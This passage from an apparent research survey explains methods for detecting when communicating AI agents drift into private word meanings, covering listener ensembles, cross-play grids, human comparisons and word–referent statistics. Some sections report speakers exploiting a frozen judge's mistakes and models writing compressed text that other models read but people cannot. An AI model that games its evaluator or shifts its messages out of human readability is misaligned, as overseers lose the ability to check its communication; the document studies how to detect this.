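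One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in the game's captions. On new games, it succeeded in 90% of rounds with its training listener and 80% with a held-out listener. Another speaker, which could use the full vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 (about 51,000 tokens), succeeded in 94% of rounds with its training listener but only 36% with a held-out listener, where guessing gives 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it produced came from the game's captions.

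The second speaker's messages were mostly nonsense, so a reader would notice them at once. The ten-point gap with the small vocabulary is closer to the problem of fluent dialogue, because every word in those messages was familiar. But the speaker may have learned only which descriptions its listener handled well, without any word acquiring a new sense.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's confidence. Faced with a message that means nothing to it, a good listener should give each of the three pictures a probability of one third. They measured this with entropy,

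H = −Σ P(*i* | *m*) log P(*i* | *m*),

which is 0 when the listener is certain and log 3, about 1.1, when it has no preference. The listener's entropy was very low even for messages without a single token from the captions.

This can happen because the formula for P has no option for "none of these". The probabilities must add up to 1, so any accidental difference between match scores becomes a preference. The listener was not trained to handle unfamiliar tokens sensibly, and a speaker that can try thousands of them can find the ones that happen to favour the right picture.

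The unfamiliar messages in the entropy test came from a speaker trained to make a single listener confident, so some of the low entropy was a result of that training. Random strings of tokens would better measure how the listener treats text it has never seen.

Ensembles helped. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several listeners, each with its own random starting values and training data:

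P(*t* | *m*) = (1/*n*) Σ Pⱼ(*t* | *m*).

Suppose three listeners receive a meaningless message, and each assigns a probability of 0.98 to a different picture. The average is one third for each picture, so the speaker gets little reward for that message. All three pick the same picture for "red square", so ordinary descriptions still get a high reward. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that came from the captions rose from 1% to 48%. The gap between training and held-out listeners closed as the ensemble grew.

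Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, which runs a single network many times with a random tenth of its units switched off. This did not help. The outputs differed too little between runs, probably because every run used the same learned parameters and so made the same accidental associations. Switching off up to three tenths of the units made no difference.

A single frozen listener may misinterpret a message because of a quirk of its own training, or it may happen to share the speaker's odd usage. Testing with several separately trained listeners makes both cases easier to spot, if the tester records how much their interpretations differ as well as their average success.

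### When the test becomes the reward

Lazaridou and colleagues had a frozen listener that did predict human success. It had trained only on human captions, always the caption that shared the fewest words with those of the other picture. For the multi-task speaker, whose joint listener succeeded in 94% of difficult rounds, the frozen listener succeeded in 71%, the same as people. Across the 13 speakers that used English words, the correlation between the frozen listener's success rates and people's is about 0.84. For the joint listeners it is about −0.19. (These correlations are not in the paper but follow from its success rates.)

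For some speakers, the frozen listener's accuracy was a poor guide to how well people understood the messages. One speaker was trained first on captions and then on reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original language. The frozen listener interpreted 77% of its messages correctly, while people understood only 69%. The error was reversed for random human captions, where the listener scored 72% and people scored 81%.

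The researchers then retrained four of the speakers with this listener as the reward. The table compares the listener's success with people's before and after retraining. Lazaridou and colleagues do not report the differences, which are calculated here from the published rates.

| Speaker | Before: frozen listener | Before: people | Difference | After: frozen listener | After: people | Difference |
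|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training with language penalty | 0.77 | 0.69 | +0.08 | 0.81 | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| Multi-task speaker | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | +0.12 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 | +0.07 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 | +0.01 |

The frozen listener's score rose relative to people's for three of the four speakers. If each human figure is again based on 400 judgements and each model figure on 1,000 rounds, the change is about three standard errors for the multi-task speaker and a little over two for the product-of-experts reranker. The other two changes could be due to chance.

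The new reward raised people's success with most of the speakers (three), most likely because a listener that can't adapt leaves less room for private conventions. But the frozen listener's score became a worse measure of how much people benefited. For the multi-task speaker, the score rose by 9 points while people's success fell by 3.

A judge that developers use in training is no longer held out, even if its parameters never change, because the speaker learns whatever raises the score, and some of what it learns exploits the judge's mistakes. Selection can have a similar effect. If a team trains fifty speakers and keeps the one that scores highest with a particular listener, that score will tend to overstate how well the chosen speaker communicates.

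### Standing in for people with current models

Today's vision–language models, which accept both pictures and text, are much better at reading than the small networks of 2020. That makes them attractive as held-out listeners, but a model may fail on messages that any adult would follow, which can make an ordinary speaker appear to have a private code. It may also understand messages that people can't follow, in which case a real private code can go unnoticed.

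In a recent comparison, Wright and Suhr trained speakers with listeners based on the model Molmo, then tested the speakers on people and on Qwen2.5-VL, a model from another developer. Qwen had to draw a box around the object, while people only had to click on it, so only the directions of change are comparable.

One speaker was rewarded for the words up to the point where Molmo first found the object, and its descriptions shrank to about two words. Qwen's success rate barely changed, from 45.7% to 46.2%, but people's fell from 75.2% to 66.8%. Another speaker was rewarded for words that moved Molmo's guess closer to the object. Qwen's success rate rose to 52.1%, while people's was 73.9%, no better than before. Both rates rose with a speaker that was rewarded only for Molmo's final success, to 61.9% for Qwen and 86.0% for people. Wright and Suhr point out that Molmo was trained to understand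 coordinates, which people can't easily use to find something in a photograph.

The problem is easier to see in text that models can read and people mostly can't. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents as far as possible for "another equally intelligent LLM" to read. The resulting text, which they call BabelTele, mixes abbreviations, symbols and several languages. In a compressed court judgment, for instance, "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab" means that a company became jointly liable by lending out its professional qualification.

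University students answered multiple-choice questions about ten long passages, using either the original text or a version that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had compressed. The students did worse with the compressed version, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The sample was small, and some of the students' difficulty may have come from not knowing all the languages in the text. Other models could also understand Gemini's compressed text. In a larger test with 214 questions, six models from different developers, including Gemini, kept between 85% and 91% of their normal accuracy on it.

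An ensemble of models would not catch the problem with BabelTele. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in one model's training, but models from competing companies shared an ability to understand BabelTele that the human readers lacked. A fluency check would catch it easily, because perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 9.63 to 176.60 for one version of Meta's Llama. Repurposed words would not cause a similar rise, because the sentences around them remain ordinary English. BabelTele is therefore not an example of repurposed words, but it shows that a model's success on a message doesn't guarantee that people would understand it.

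A model related to the speaker is an especially poor substitute for a human reader. In Carmeli and colleagues' flag game, a second copy of GPT-4o scored 71% on the invented one-word messages, while people scored 43%. Three models from other developers scored 48%, 47% and 24%. Two of them came within five points of people, so a model from another family would have given a more realistic estimate of human performance here.

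Models have also failed where people find the task easy. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, gave nine openly available models real dialogues in which one person described a colour to another. With three plain patches of colour, the best model picked the right one 87.5% of the time, close to the 90.0% for people. With three grids of nine coloured squares each, it was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for people. The models tended to answer "right" when the word "right" appeared in the dialogue, even where it referred to a square within a grid. Newer models may do far better. The check is easy to repeat, and anyone who wants to use a model as a listener should first test it on human messages with a known human success rate.

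A model can match people's average accuracy while failing on different messages, so the average alone is not enough. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with human outsiders on chats about tangrams. It used the ten games that Boyce and colleagues had selected, in which players used idiosyncratic names. When both read a game in its original order, the models' accuracy across messages correlated with people's at 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group.

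A model's accuracy also depends on how much history it sees. Without earlier messages, the models did only slightly better than chance (8%). When they saw the earlier rounds of the same game with the correct answers, most reached about 80%. With history from other games they reached only 30% to 50%, so much of the gain came from learning that group's own names. A model that reads the whole log therefore learns the pair's conventions. To test whether an outsider would understand a message, the tester should start a fresh session for each one.

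Models do not yet dependably say when they are unsure. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision–language models that were instructed to ask for clarification whenever they were uncertain. They often failed to recognise their own uncertainty, even in simple games. Much larger models thus show overconfidence similar to the kind that misled the speakers in 2021.

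Researchers can use a model without fully trusting it by having it read every message and having people read a random sample. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of 10,000 messages. On a random sample of 400 of them, the model succeeds on 81% and people succeed on 74%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 80% corrects the model's average error and gives an estimate of 73% for people on the whole set.

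This saves human work only if the model and people agree closely enough about individual messages. If their results have equal variance, the difference between them has 2(1 − *r*) times that variance, where *r* is their correlation, so the corrected estimate is more precise than the plain human average only if *r* is above one half. At 0.27, the highest correlation that Tan and colleagues found with messages in their original order, the corrected estimate would be less precise, and the tester would do better to use the 400 human answers alone.

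## Exchanging partners between separately trained agents

Partner exchange pairs a speaker from one training run with a listener from another, instead of testing messages on human or model listeners, who bring their own knowledge of English. It assumes that a private convention is partly an accident of one run, so a listener from another run may not share it. In the two-message game, for example, a speaker that learned the reversed code will fail with a listener that learned English, although each succeeds with its own partner.

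Accidental agreement becomes less likely as the vocabulary grows. If two runs each settled on a random one-to-one code for *n* equally common words, they would agree on one word on average, so a mixed pair would succeed about 1/*n* of the time. But agents that start with some English don't choose their codes at random, and they may change the meanings of only a few words. If those words matter in 2% of rounds, exchanging partners can lower the success rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

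### Reading the grid

The tester trains the same kind of pair several times from different random seeds, which set the starting values and other chance elements of training. The tester then freezes all the agents and has every speaker play with every listener. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the success rate of speaker *i* with listener *j*. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard summary of such a grid for *n* runs:

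trained partners = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢᵢ

exchanged partners = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ *s*ᵢⱼ, for *i* ≠ *j*.

When agents from several training runs are paired in every combination, their scores form a matrix with same-run pairs on the diagonal. Self-play performance is the average along the diagonal, and cross-play performance is the average of all other entries. A large difference between the two suggests that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own run.

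Suppose four pairs, A to D, learn the two-message game. A, B and C end up using the English meanings, while D ends up with the reversed code.

| | Listener A | Listener B | Listener C | Listener D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Speaker B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Speaker C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Speaker D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The exchanged pairs average 50%, the score expected from guessing, although no pair is guessing. The individual cells are more informative than the average because they show which runs' agents understand each other. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, uses a similar grid to identify the conventions in a group of agents.

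The grid can't show which group speaks English. If A, B and C had learned the reversed code and D had learned English, every number in the table would be the same. To settle this, the tester needs to add at least one agent that learned its language only from people.

A weak run can also distort the average. With twelve runs there are 132 exchanged pairs, and each run takes part in 22 of them. The diagonal, which shows how each agent does with its own partner, helps identify weak runs because an incompetent agent does badly even there. The 132 results come from only twelve independent runs, so treating them as independent makes the average look too precise. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each run in only one exchanged pair when they estimate the error.

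### Cross-play in Hanabi

The method comes from research on agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) called it cross-play and tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own. A hint points out all the partner's cards of a named colour or number.

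The researchers trained twelve agents with one standard method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. The hint was true in both cases, as "Mike has a hat" was in the image game. Exchanging partners can therefore also expose meanings that agents have added to true messages.

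Hu and colleagues then changed the training so that each agent played with a partner for whom the colours were randomly relabelled. This discourages conventions that depend on a particular colour. The average score with exchanged partners rose to 15.32, or 18.28 without the worst agent.

### A strategy game with fluent instructions

Hanabi has no English sentences, so it can't show whether ordinary words have changed their meaning. The strategy game that Jacob and colleagues used is closer to that problem. The player has to gather resources, build an army and destroy the opponent's town centre. The speaker sees the game state and picks one of 500 common human-written instructions, such as "attack with dragon", so every message is fluent. The listener sees the instruction and the game state, and chooses an action for every unit.

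Both agents first learned to imitate people from 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. They then trained together against rule-based opponents, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. In single-task training, one speaker and one listener played under the original rules. In multi-task training, one listener played with three speakers, each under different rules about which units were strong against which.

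Jacob and colleagues replaced the trained speaker with one that had only learned to imitate people. They expected that a listener whose word meanings had drifted less would do better with this speaker. The table gives win rates under the original rules. The drops are calculated here from the published rates.

| Listener's training | Trained speaker | Human-imitating speaker | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
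| Single-task | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 points |
| Multi-task | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 points |
| Single-task, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 points |
| Multi-task, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 points |

The listener could in principle win by watching the game and ignoring its instructions. To check this, Jacob and colleagues paired the multi-task listener with a speaker that chose instructions at random. The pair won 33.2% of games under a new set of rules, variant D, compared with 88.3% when the speaker had trained under those rules, so the listener did use its instructions. There is no such control for the original rules or for the single-task listener, so we don't know how many of the wins in the table depended on the speaker's instructions.

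### Better play or steadier meanings

The multi-task listener wins more often with the human-imitating speaker, 60.7% against 48.4%, and Jacob and colleagues take this as evidence that its word meanings drifted less. But the multi-task pair was already 10.8 points ahead before the exchange, so the drops in win rate differ by only 1.5 points. If each rate comes from 2,000 separate games, that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.1 points. At least part of the multi-task advantage therefore probably comes from better play. With three times as much training, the drops differ by 4.3 points, a little over two standard errors, which is somewhat better evidence for steadier meanings.

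The amount of training matters too. Each set of rules came with 15,000 games, so the multi-task listener played 45,000 games and the single-task listener only 15,000. When the single-task listener also played 45,000, the two did about equally well with the human-imitating speaker (59.2% and 60.7%). The multi-task listener still led by 2 to 4 points with speakers trained under three other sets of rules, but its experience with varied rules may have helped it there.

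The drops in win rate also reflect skill as well as meaning, because the human-imitating speaker is a weaker strategist. When it played with a listener that also only imitated people, the pair won 30.3% of games. A competent listener that follows a poor instruction exactly can still lose. Under variant D, the multi-task listener's win rate fell from 88.3% to 41% when its speaker had trained under different rules, and bad advice could explain much of that fall even if no word had changed meaning.

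Pairing the trained speaker with the human-imitating listener would help to separate the two explanations, but Jacob and colleagues do not report this pairing. Replacing the human-imitating listener with the single-task listener raised the human-imitating speaker's win rate from 30.3% to 48.4%, a gain of 18.1 points. If that gain came only from better play, the reverse swap should lower the trained speaker's win rate by a similar amount, from 65.7% to about 47.6%. A much lower rate would suggest that the trained speaker relied on meanings that only its own partner had learned. Win rates need not add up this neatly, but the comparison would be more informative than the drop alone.

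### Thirty runs reading each other's reasoning

Sullivan and Koller applied a similar idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their October 2026 paper combines three theorems with an experiment. The theorems define drift as the divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over questions *x*:

drift = E Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) log [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)].

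Here *P* is the probability in human language of a piece of reasoning *z* followed by an answer *y*, π is the model's probability for the same text, and the sum is over all possible texts.

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only correct answers allows unlimited drift (Theorem 1) by constructing a model that always writes the reasoning a person is least likely to write, and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it drives the probability of ordinary reasoning towards zero. Imitation training limits drift (Theorem 2) because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to its examples.

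Under Theorem 3, any cap on drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The proof holds even if the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't show that better performance requires stranger language. Suppose people give a wrong answer 1% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. A model that writes the same reasoning but errs only once in a million times has a drift of about 0.08, and the figure grows without limit as its errors disappear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a correct answer after human-like faulty reasoning would mean the reasoning had acquired a new interpretation. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that reasons better in ordinary English.

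Sullivan and Koller trained three small models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school arithmetic problems. Each model had five runs of reward training and five of imitation training, for 30 runs in total. The researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through. Three outside models then guessed the answer that the trained model went on to give, without seeing the question. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model with the same type of training did the guessing.

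The table compares how easy the reasoning was to follow after reward training and after imitation training. A negative number means it was harder to follow after reward training. Each number is the area under a curve of differences across the cut-off points, so the signs and relative sizes matter more than the absolute values. The matched comparisons use versions with similar accuracy.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
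|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside models | Matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other runs | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other runs | Matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Qwen came out differently because it could already solve many of the problems. Before training, all three models tended to answer a question and then invent new ones, while the scoring counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was correct 20% of the time, but in another 41% of cases its first answer was correct and a later one replaced it. Its accuracy after reward training was 79%, so learning to stop accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. On the same count, Llama started at only 8% and reached 23%, and Gemma went from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that each run then drifts in its own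 direction.

The second conclusion is less secure because Sullivan and Koller do not report how well each run could guess its own answers from the same cut-off reasoning without the question. Llama's reasoning became harder for both outsiders and other runs, which could mean it was just less clear. In the printed examples, the reward-trained Llama often restates the facts of the problem one at a time before calculating anything. Halfway through reasoning like this, a reader has less information for guessing the answer, even if every word has its normal meaning.

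These are also reasoning traces, not dialogue, so no second agent adapted to the writer during training. The experiment used one set of problems, and Sullivan and Koller note that the drift was milder than in some frontier-model reasoning.

### When separate runs drift the same way

Partner exchange detects only differences between runs. Agents that share a starting model, training data or rules may change a word's meaning in the same way and still understand each other. In the strategy game, for example, spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen, so a listener that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen gains a small advantage. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is why "swordman" shifted more than other words. Every run under those rules would face the same pressure, and two listeners that had both made the change would look consistent in the grid.

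Agents from separate Hanabi training runs sometimes settle on the same convention. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with randomly relabelled colours tend to hint a card's number to mean that the partner should play it, and the partner often does so without knowing the card's colour. The relabelling prevents conventions about particular colours but doesn't affect the numbers, so agents from different runs can adopt the same number convention.

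People can also share conventions with partners they have never met. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) analyses Hanabi games from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Fukushima and Puphal calculated how likely each played card was to fail if the player knew only what the hints literally revealed. The human players' cards failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted, compared with 1.6 points for agents trained to read hints literally. Part of the human figure may come from partners choosing to hint cards that are safe to play. Even so, members of this community could probably exchange partners easily while relying heavily on meanings that the hints don't literally have.

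Good results between runs are therefore weak evidence that people would understand the agents. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents from one training method on Hanabi. The agents scored 24.48 with their own partners and 24.43 with partners from other runs, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows the community's conventions. The last score doesn't prove that the agents had a code of their own, since an agent that took every hint literally would also misunderstand that bot. Chirra and colleagues call success between runs necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners.

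Hu and colleagues saw the same problem when 20 members of a board game club played with two agents. One agent came from ordinary training and scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random seed. The other came from a method that used relabelled colours, and agents trained this way averaged 22.07 with each other. People scored 9.15 with the first agent and 15.75 with the second, a much larger difference than we would expect from the grid.

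Pairing agents whose training differed in more than the random seed might expose drift they would otherwise share. Wolski and colleagues tried this with eleven versions of one training method, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. In the card game Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the extra variation revealed nothing new. But all the versions used the same method, which was designed to prevent arbitrary conventions, and learned the same game. Pairing agents with different training data or starting models would be a stronger test.

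### Exchanging partners between language models

Two copies of one language model start a dialogue with the same training. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other over 50 rounds. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% correct in the first ten rounds to 99% by rounds 31 to 40. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 improved from 54% to only about 70%, while pairs of people went from 81% to 93%. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was told to write short descriptions based on what the figures resembled, as people do. Its accuracy with people improved but stayed well below that of human pairs.

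Replacing one GPT-5 copy with another would not reveal this difficulty. The result doesn't show that the copies gave words private meanings, since GPT-5 may interpret the figures differently from people. But accuracy started at only 56%, which suggests that the copies learned something during the game. Swapping partners halfway through would test whether what they learned was specific to each pair. If accuracy fell back towards 56%, the pairs had developed their own conventions, and if it stayed near 99%, they had probably all arrived at the same descriptions.

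Researchers can also exchange partners in finished transcripts. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took rounds about the same figure from different tangram conversations and combined one speaker from each into an artificial pair. They then measured how many turns contained an expression that both speakers used. With people, the odds of finding one were about seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. With GPT-5, the share was about 98% of turns in both, with no clear difference. However, GPT-5's turns were roughly eight times as long as people's, so some overlap was almost inevitable.

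This version of the test compares wording, so it can miss differences in meaning. If two pairs both wrote "swordman" constantly, but one used it for swordmen and the other for spearmen, their transcripts would overlap as much as if they agreed on the meaning. The test can detect a repurposed word only if the exchanged listener has to act on the message.

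## Counting what each word is used for

A large comprehension gap or a failed partner exchange shows that outsiders have trouble with a speaker's messages, but not which words are responsible. A tester can find those words by counting what each word is used for. The counts go in a word–referent table, which has a row for every word and a column for every referent or action. For example, "punk" was used 15 times in 35 captions about a child, so the cell for "punk" and that child would contain 15.

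### Building the tables

A full comparison needs four tables, one each for the speaker and the listener before and after joint training. The tester keeps frozen copies of both agents from each stage and has the earlier and later pairs play the same scenes. For every word in a message, the tester records the correct referent in the speaker's table and the listener's choice in the listener's table.

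Suppose two agents move goods around a warehouse, and the word "crate" appears in 40 messages at each stage.

| Agent and stage | Crates | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, before joint training | 38 | 2 |
| Speaker, after joint training | 9 | 31 |
| Listener, before joint training | 37 | 3 |
| Listener, after joint training | 8 | 32 |

After training, the speaker mostly writes "crate" when the target is a barrel, and the listener mostly fetches a barrel when it reads "crate". We would expect this pattern from a repurposed word. If only the speaker's counts had changed, the speaker would be making mistakes, because the listener would still be fetching crates. If only the listener's counts had changed, the listener would be misreading correct instructions. Even when both change, the listener may be relying on another word in the message. The tester can check this by changing the scene or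 the wording.

Using the same scenes matters because a speaker whose usage hasn't changed could otherwise produce the same counts. Suppose it calls every crate a "crate" and also one barrel in ten. It would use the word 40 times in scenes with 38 crates and 20 barrels, and 40 times in scenes with 9 crates and 310 barrels, but the number of uses for barrels would rise from 2 to 31. If the tester has only old logs with different scenes, comparing the share of barrels that the speaker calls "crate" is safer, since that share is 10% in both cases.

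### A game with a known dictionary

The comparison is easiest when the tester knows the correct word for everything. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) uses such a game. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 objects. The language has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and a correct message names the object's five values in order. If the words are numbered 1 to 25 in order of property, the message for an object with the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 is "3 6 15 17 24". The listener has to reconstruct the object from the message.

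The agents first learned the correct messages for only 10 objects. With more examples they solved the whole game in the correct language, which left no drift to study. They then trained together on 30 other objects, and the researchers tested them on the remaining 3,100 or so with two scores:

language score = (1/(*Np*)) Σ [*s*(*o*)ₗ = *L*(*o*)ₗ]

task score = (1/(*Np*)) Σ [*r*(*s*(*o*))ₗ = *o*ₗ].

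Here *N* is the number of test objects and *p* is the number of properties, 5. The sums run over every object *o* and every position *l* in the message. *L*(*o*) is the correct message, *s*(*o*) is the speaker's message, and *r*(*s*(*o*)) is the object that the listener reconstructs from it. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false. The language score is the share of words the speaker gets right, and the task score is the share of properties the listener gets right.

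Both scores count the cases in which the word and the property are both right, so these cancel when we subtract one score from the other:

task score − language score = (wrong word, right property) − (right word, wrong property).

If the task score is 0.80 and the language score is 0.70, the listener must have recovered at least 10% of the properties from a wrong word. Some of these could be lucky guesses. A listener that guessed whenever the word was wrong would be right one time in five, which adds at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The remaining points, at least 4, would require the listener to get information from words that are wrong by the dictionary. Equal scores don't rule out repurposed words, because the listener's errors on correct words can offset them.

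Both scores were about 65% before joint training. Lu and colleagues then tried training on the task alone and training that also included continued practice on the 10 correct examples. Both methods raised both scores, but the task score ended up above the language score, which the researchers took as a sign of drift. A developer who tracked only the language score would have seen an improvement and missed this gap.

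An average can also hide a change to a single word. Lu and colleagues followed one property value through training and found that the speaker at first usually used the correct word, word 22, but gradually replaced it with word 21. This count covers only the speaker, so it doesn't show whether the listener learned the new use.

The researchers also drew each speaker's table as a map, with property values as rows and words as columns. In a perfect map, only the cells on the diagonal are filled. The map for a speaker that had invented its own code from scratch showed that it used the same words for several values. Speakers with higher language scores had maps closer to the diagonal.

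### Instructions and units in the strategy game

Jacob and colleagues made a similar table for the listeners in their strategy game. They gave a listener randomly chosen instructions and kept the cases where the instruction said to create, build, train or make a named type of unit and the listener produced a unit of any type. They then calculated how often the listener produced each type of unit in response to each name.

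If the listener always built what the instruction named, every entry off the diagonal would be zero. These entries added up to 2.98 for the listener with single-task training and 1.98 for the one with multi-task training. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the game, lists seven types of unit: peasants, spearmen, swordmen, cavalry, dragons, archers and catapults. The probabilities for each name add up to 1, so if the table includes all seven, the single-task listener would have built a different unit from the one named 43% of the time (2.98/7), and the multi-task listener 28% of the time (1.98/7), with every name given equal weight.

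Jacob and colleagues give no such table for the listener before joint training, when it had only imitated people, so we don't know how many of these mismatches it already made. It was probably far from perfect, since Hu, Gong and colleagues found that their imitation-trained listener sometimes acted without instructions. That listener also considered the five most recent instructions, so a unit built after "build swordman" might have been a response to an earlier order. The difference between the two listeners is better evidence than either total, because both had the same design and starting point.

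The name "swordman" changed more than most, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the small advantage of building spearmen instead. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their published attack rules don't favour spearmen. A swordman does 1.5 times the normal damage to a spearman and takes half the normal damage in return. Across the five unit types they list, the two have the same total for damage dealt and the same for damage taken. Any advantage must come from something else, such as a unit's cost or speed, or the armies that opponents tend to build.

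Another possible explanation is that the listener lacks the right building. Barracks produce spearmen and blacksmiths produce swordmen, so a listener with a barracks but no blacksmith can't follow an order to build swordmen and may build spearmen instead. One way to test the original explanation would be to make swordmen the stronger unit and see whether "spearman" then drifts towards swordmen.

The table also leaves out the speaker. If the speaker still sends "build swordman" when swordmen are the best unit to have, only the listener has changed the meaning, and the word isn't repurposed. A speaker's table is harder to make for this game because no log records which unit the speaker had in mind. The tester would have to infer it from the game state, for example by asking expert players which unit they would build.

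### Matching words to concepts one to one

When many words change meaning at once, several may have their highest count in the same column, which makes it hard to see how the whole vocabulary has changed. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, instead look for the best one-to-one pairing of words and concepts. They designed the method for codes that agents invent from scratch, but it also works for English words.

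The method starts by counting how often each word appears in a message about each concept, such as "red" or "triangle". A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the pairing with the highest total count in which no word or concept appears twice. The score is

score = (total count of the matched pairs) / Σ max(*m*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the number of different words in message *i* and *l*ᵢ is the number of concepts that it should express. A score of 1 means that every word has exactly one concept and every concept has exactly one word.

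For English words, the tester checks the pairing against a dictionary and flags any word paired with something other than its dictionary meaning. In the warehouse example, the outcome depends on how the speaker uses "barrel" after training. The table shows two possibilities.

| Speaker's word | Crates | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| "crate" | 9 | 31 |
| "barrel", if the words have swapped | 28 | 12 |
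| "barrel", if it has kept its meaning | 4 | 36 |

If the words have swapped meanings, the dictionary pairing accounts for 9 + 12 = 21 uses and the reversed pairing for 31 + 28 = 59, so the algorithm chooses the reversed pairing and flags both words. If "barrel" has kept its meaning, the dictionary pairing accounts for 45 uses and the reversed pairing for 35, so the algorithm flags neither word, even though the speaker uses "crate" for barrels more than three-quarters of the time. One-to-one matching can therefore miss a word that has become a synonym of another. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir also report how often words appear with concepts other than their match, which would reveal the 31 uses of "crate" for barrels.

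In one experiment, the speaker used 11 words for 17 concepts and the algorithm matched 10 of them, for a score of 0.62. The listener had to decide which objects fitted the message and was right 84% of the time. In a harder game with 50 concepts, another listener was right 77% of the time, although the score was only 0.23. Half the objects were targets, so guessing would give 50%. Agents can therefore communicate fairly well without a consistent meaning for each word.

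Small samples inflate the match score, because the algorithm picks the pairing that fits best, even if the fit is partly due to chance. In two experiments that the researchers checked, scores from 100 messages were higher than scores from larger sets, and they levelled off after about 500 messages. A tester who compares the match before and after joint training should therefore use the same number of messages for both.

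### How many uses are enough

In the warehouse example, the share of "crate" messages that referred to barrels rose from 2 in 40 to 31 in 40, or from 5% to 77.5%. The simple standard error works poorly with a count as low as 2, since it gives a 95% interval that extends below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of uses and *z* is 1.96. It runs from 1% to 17% before training and from 62% to 88% after. Combining the two intervals with Newcombe's method gives a rise of between 54 and 83 percentage points.

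A tester who checks a whole vocabulary will also find changes due to chance. With 500 words and the usual 5% threshold, about 25 unchanged words could raise false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/500 = 0.0001. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.00000000001 for "crate", well below this threshold. A word that went from 2 uses in 40 to 10 in 40 would have a *p*-value of 0.025, which would be significant if the tester had planned to check only that word, but not as one of 500. If the tester also searches 20 possible referents for each word, there are 10,000 tests and the threshold falls to 0.000005.

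These calculations treat every use as independent, but a speaker that has called a barrel a "crate" once may keep doing so for the rest of the dialogue. Forty uses from four dialogues may therefore provide little more evidence than four independent uses. The tester can count each word only once per dialogue, or estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole dialogues.

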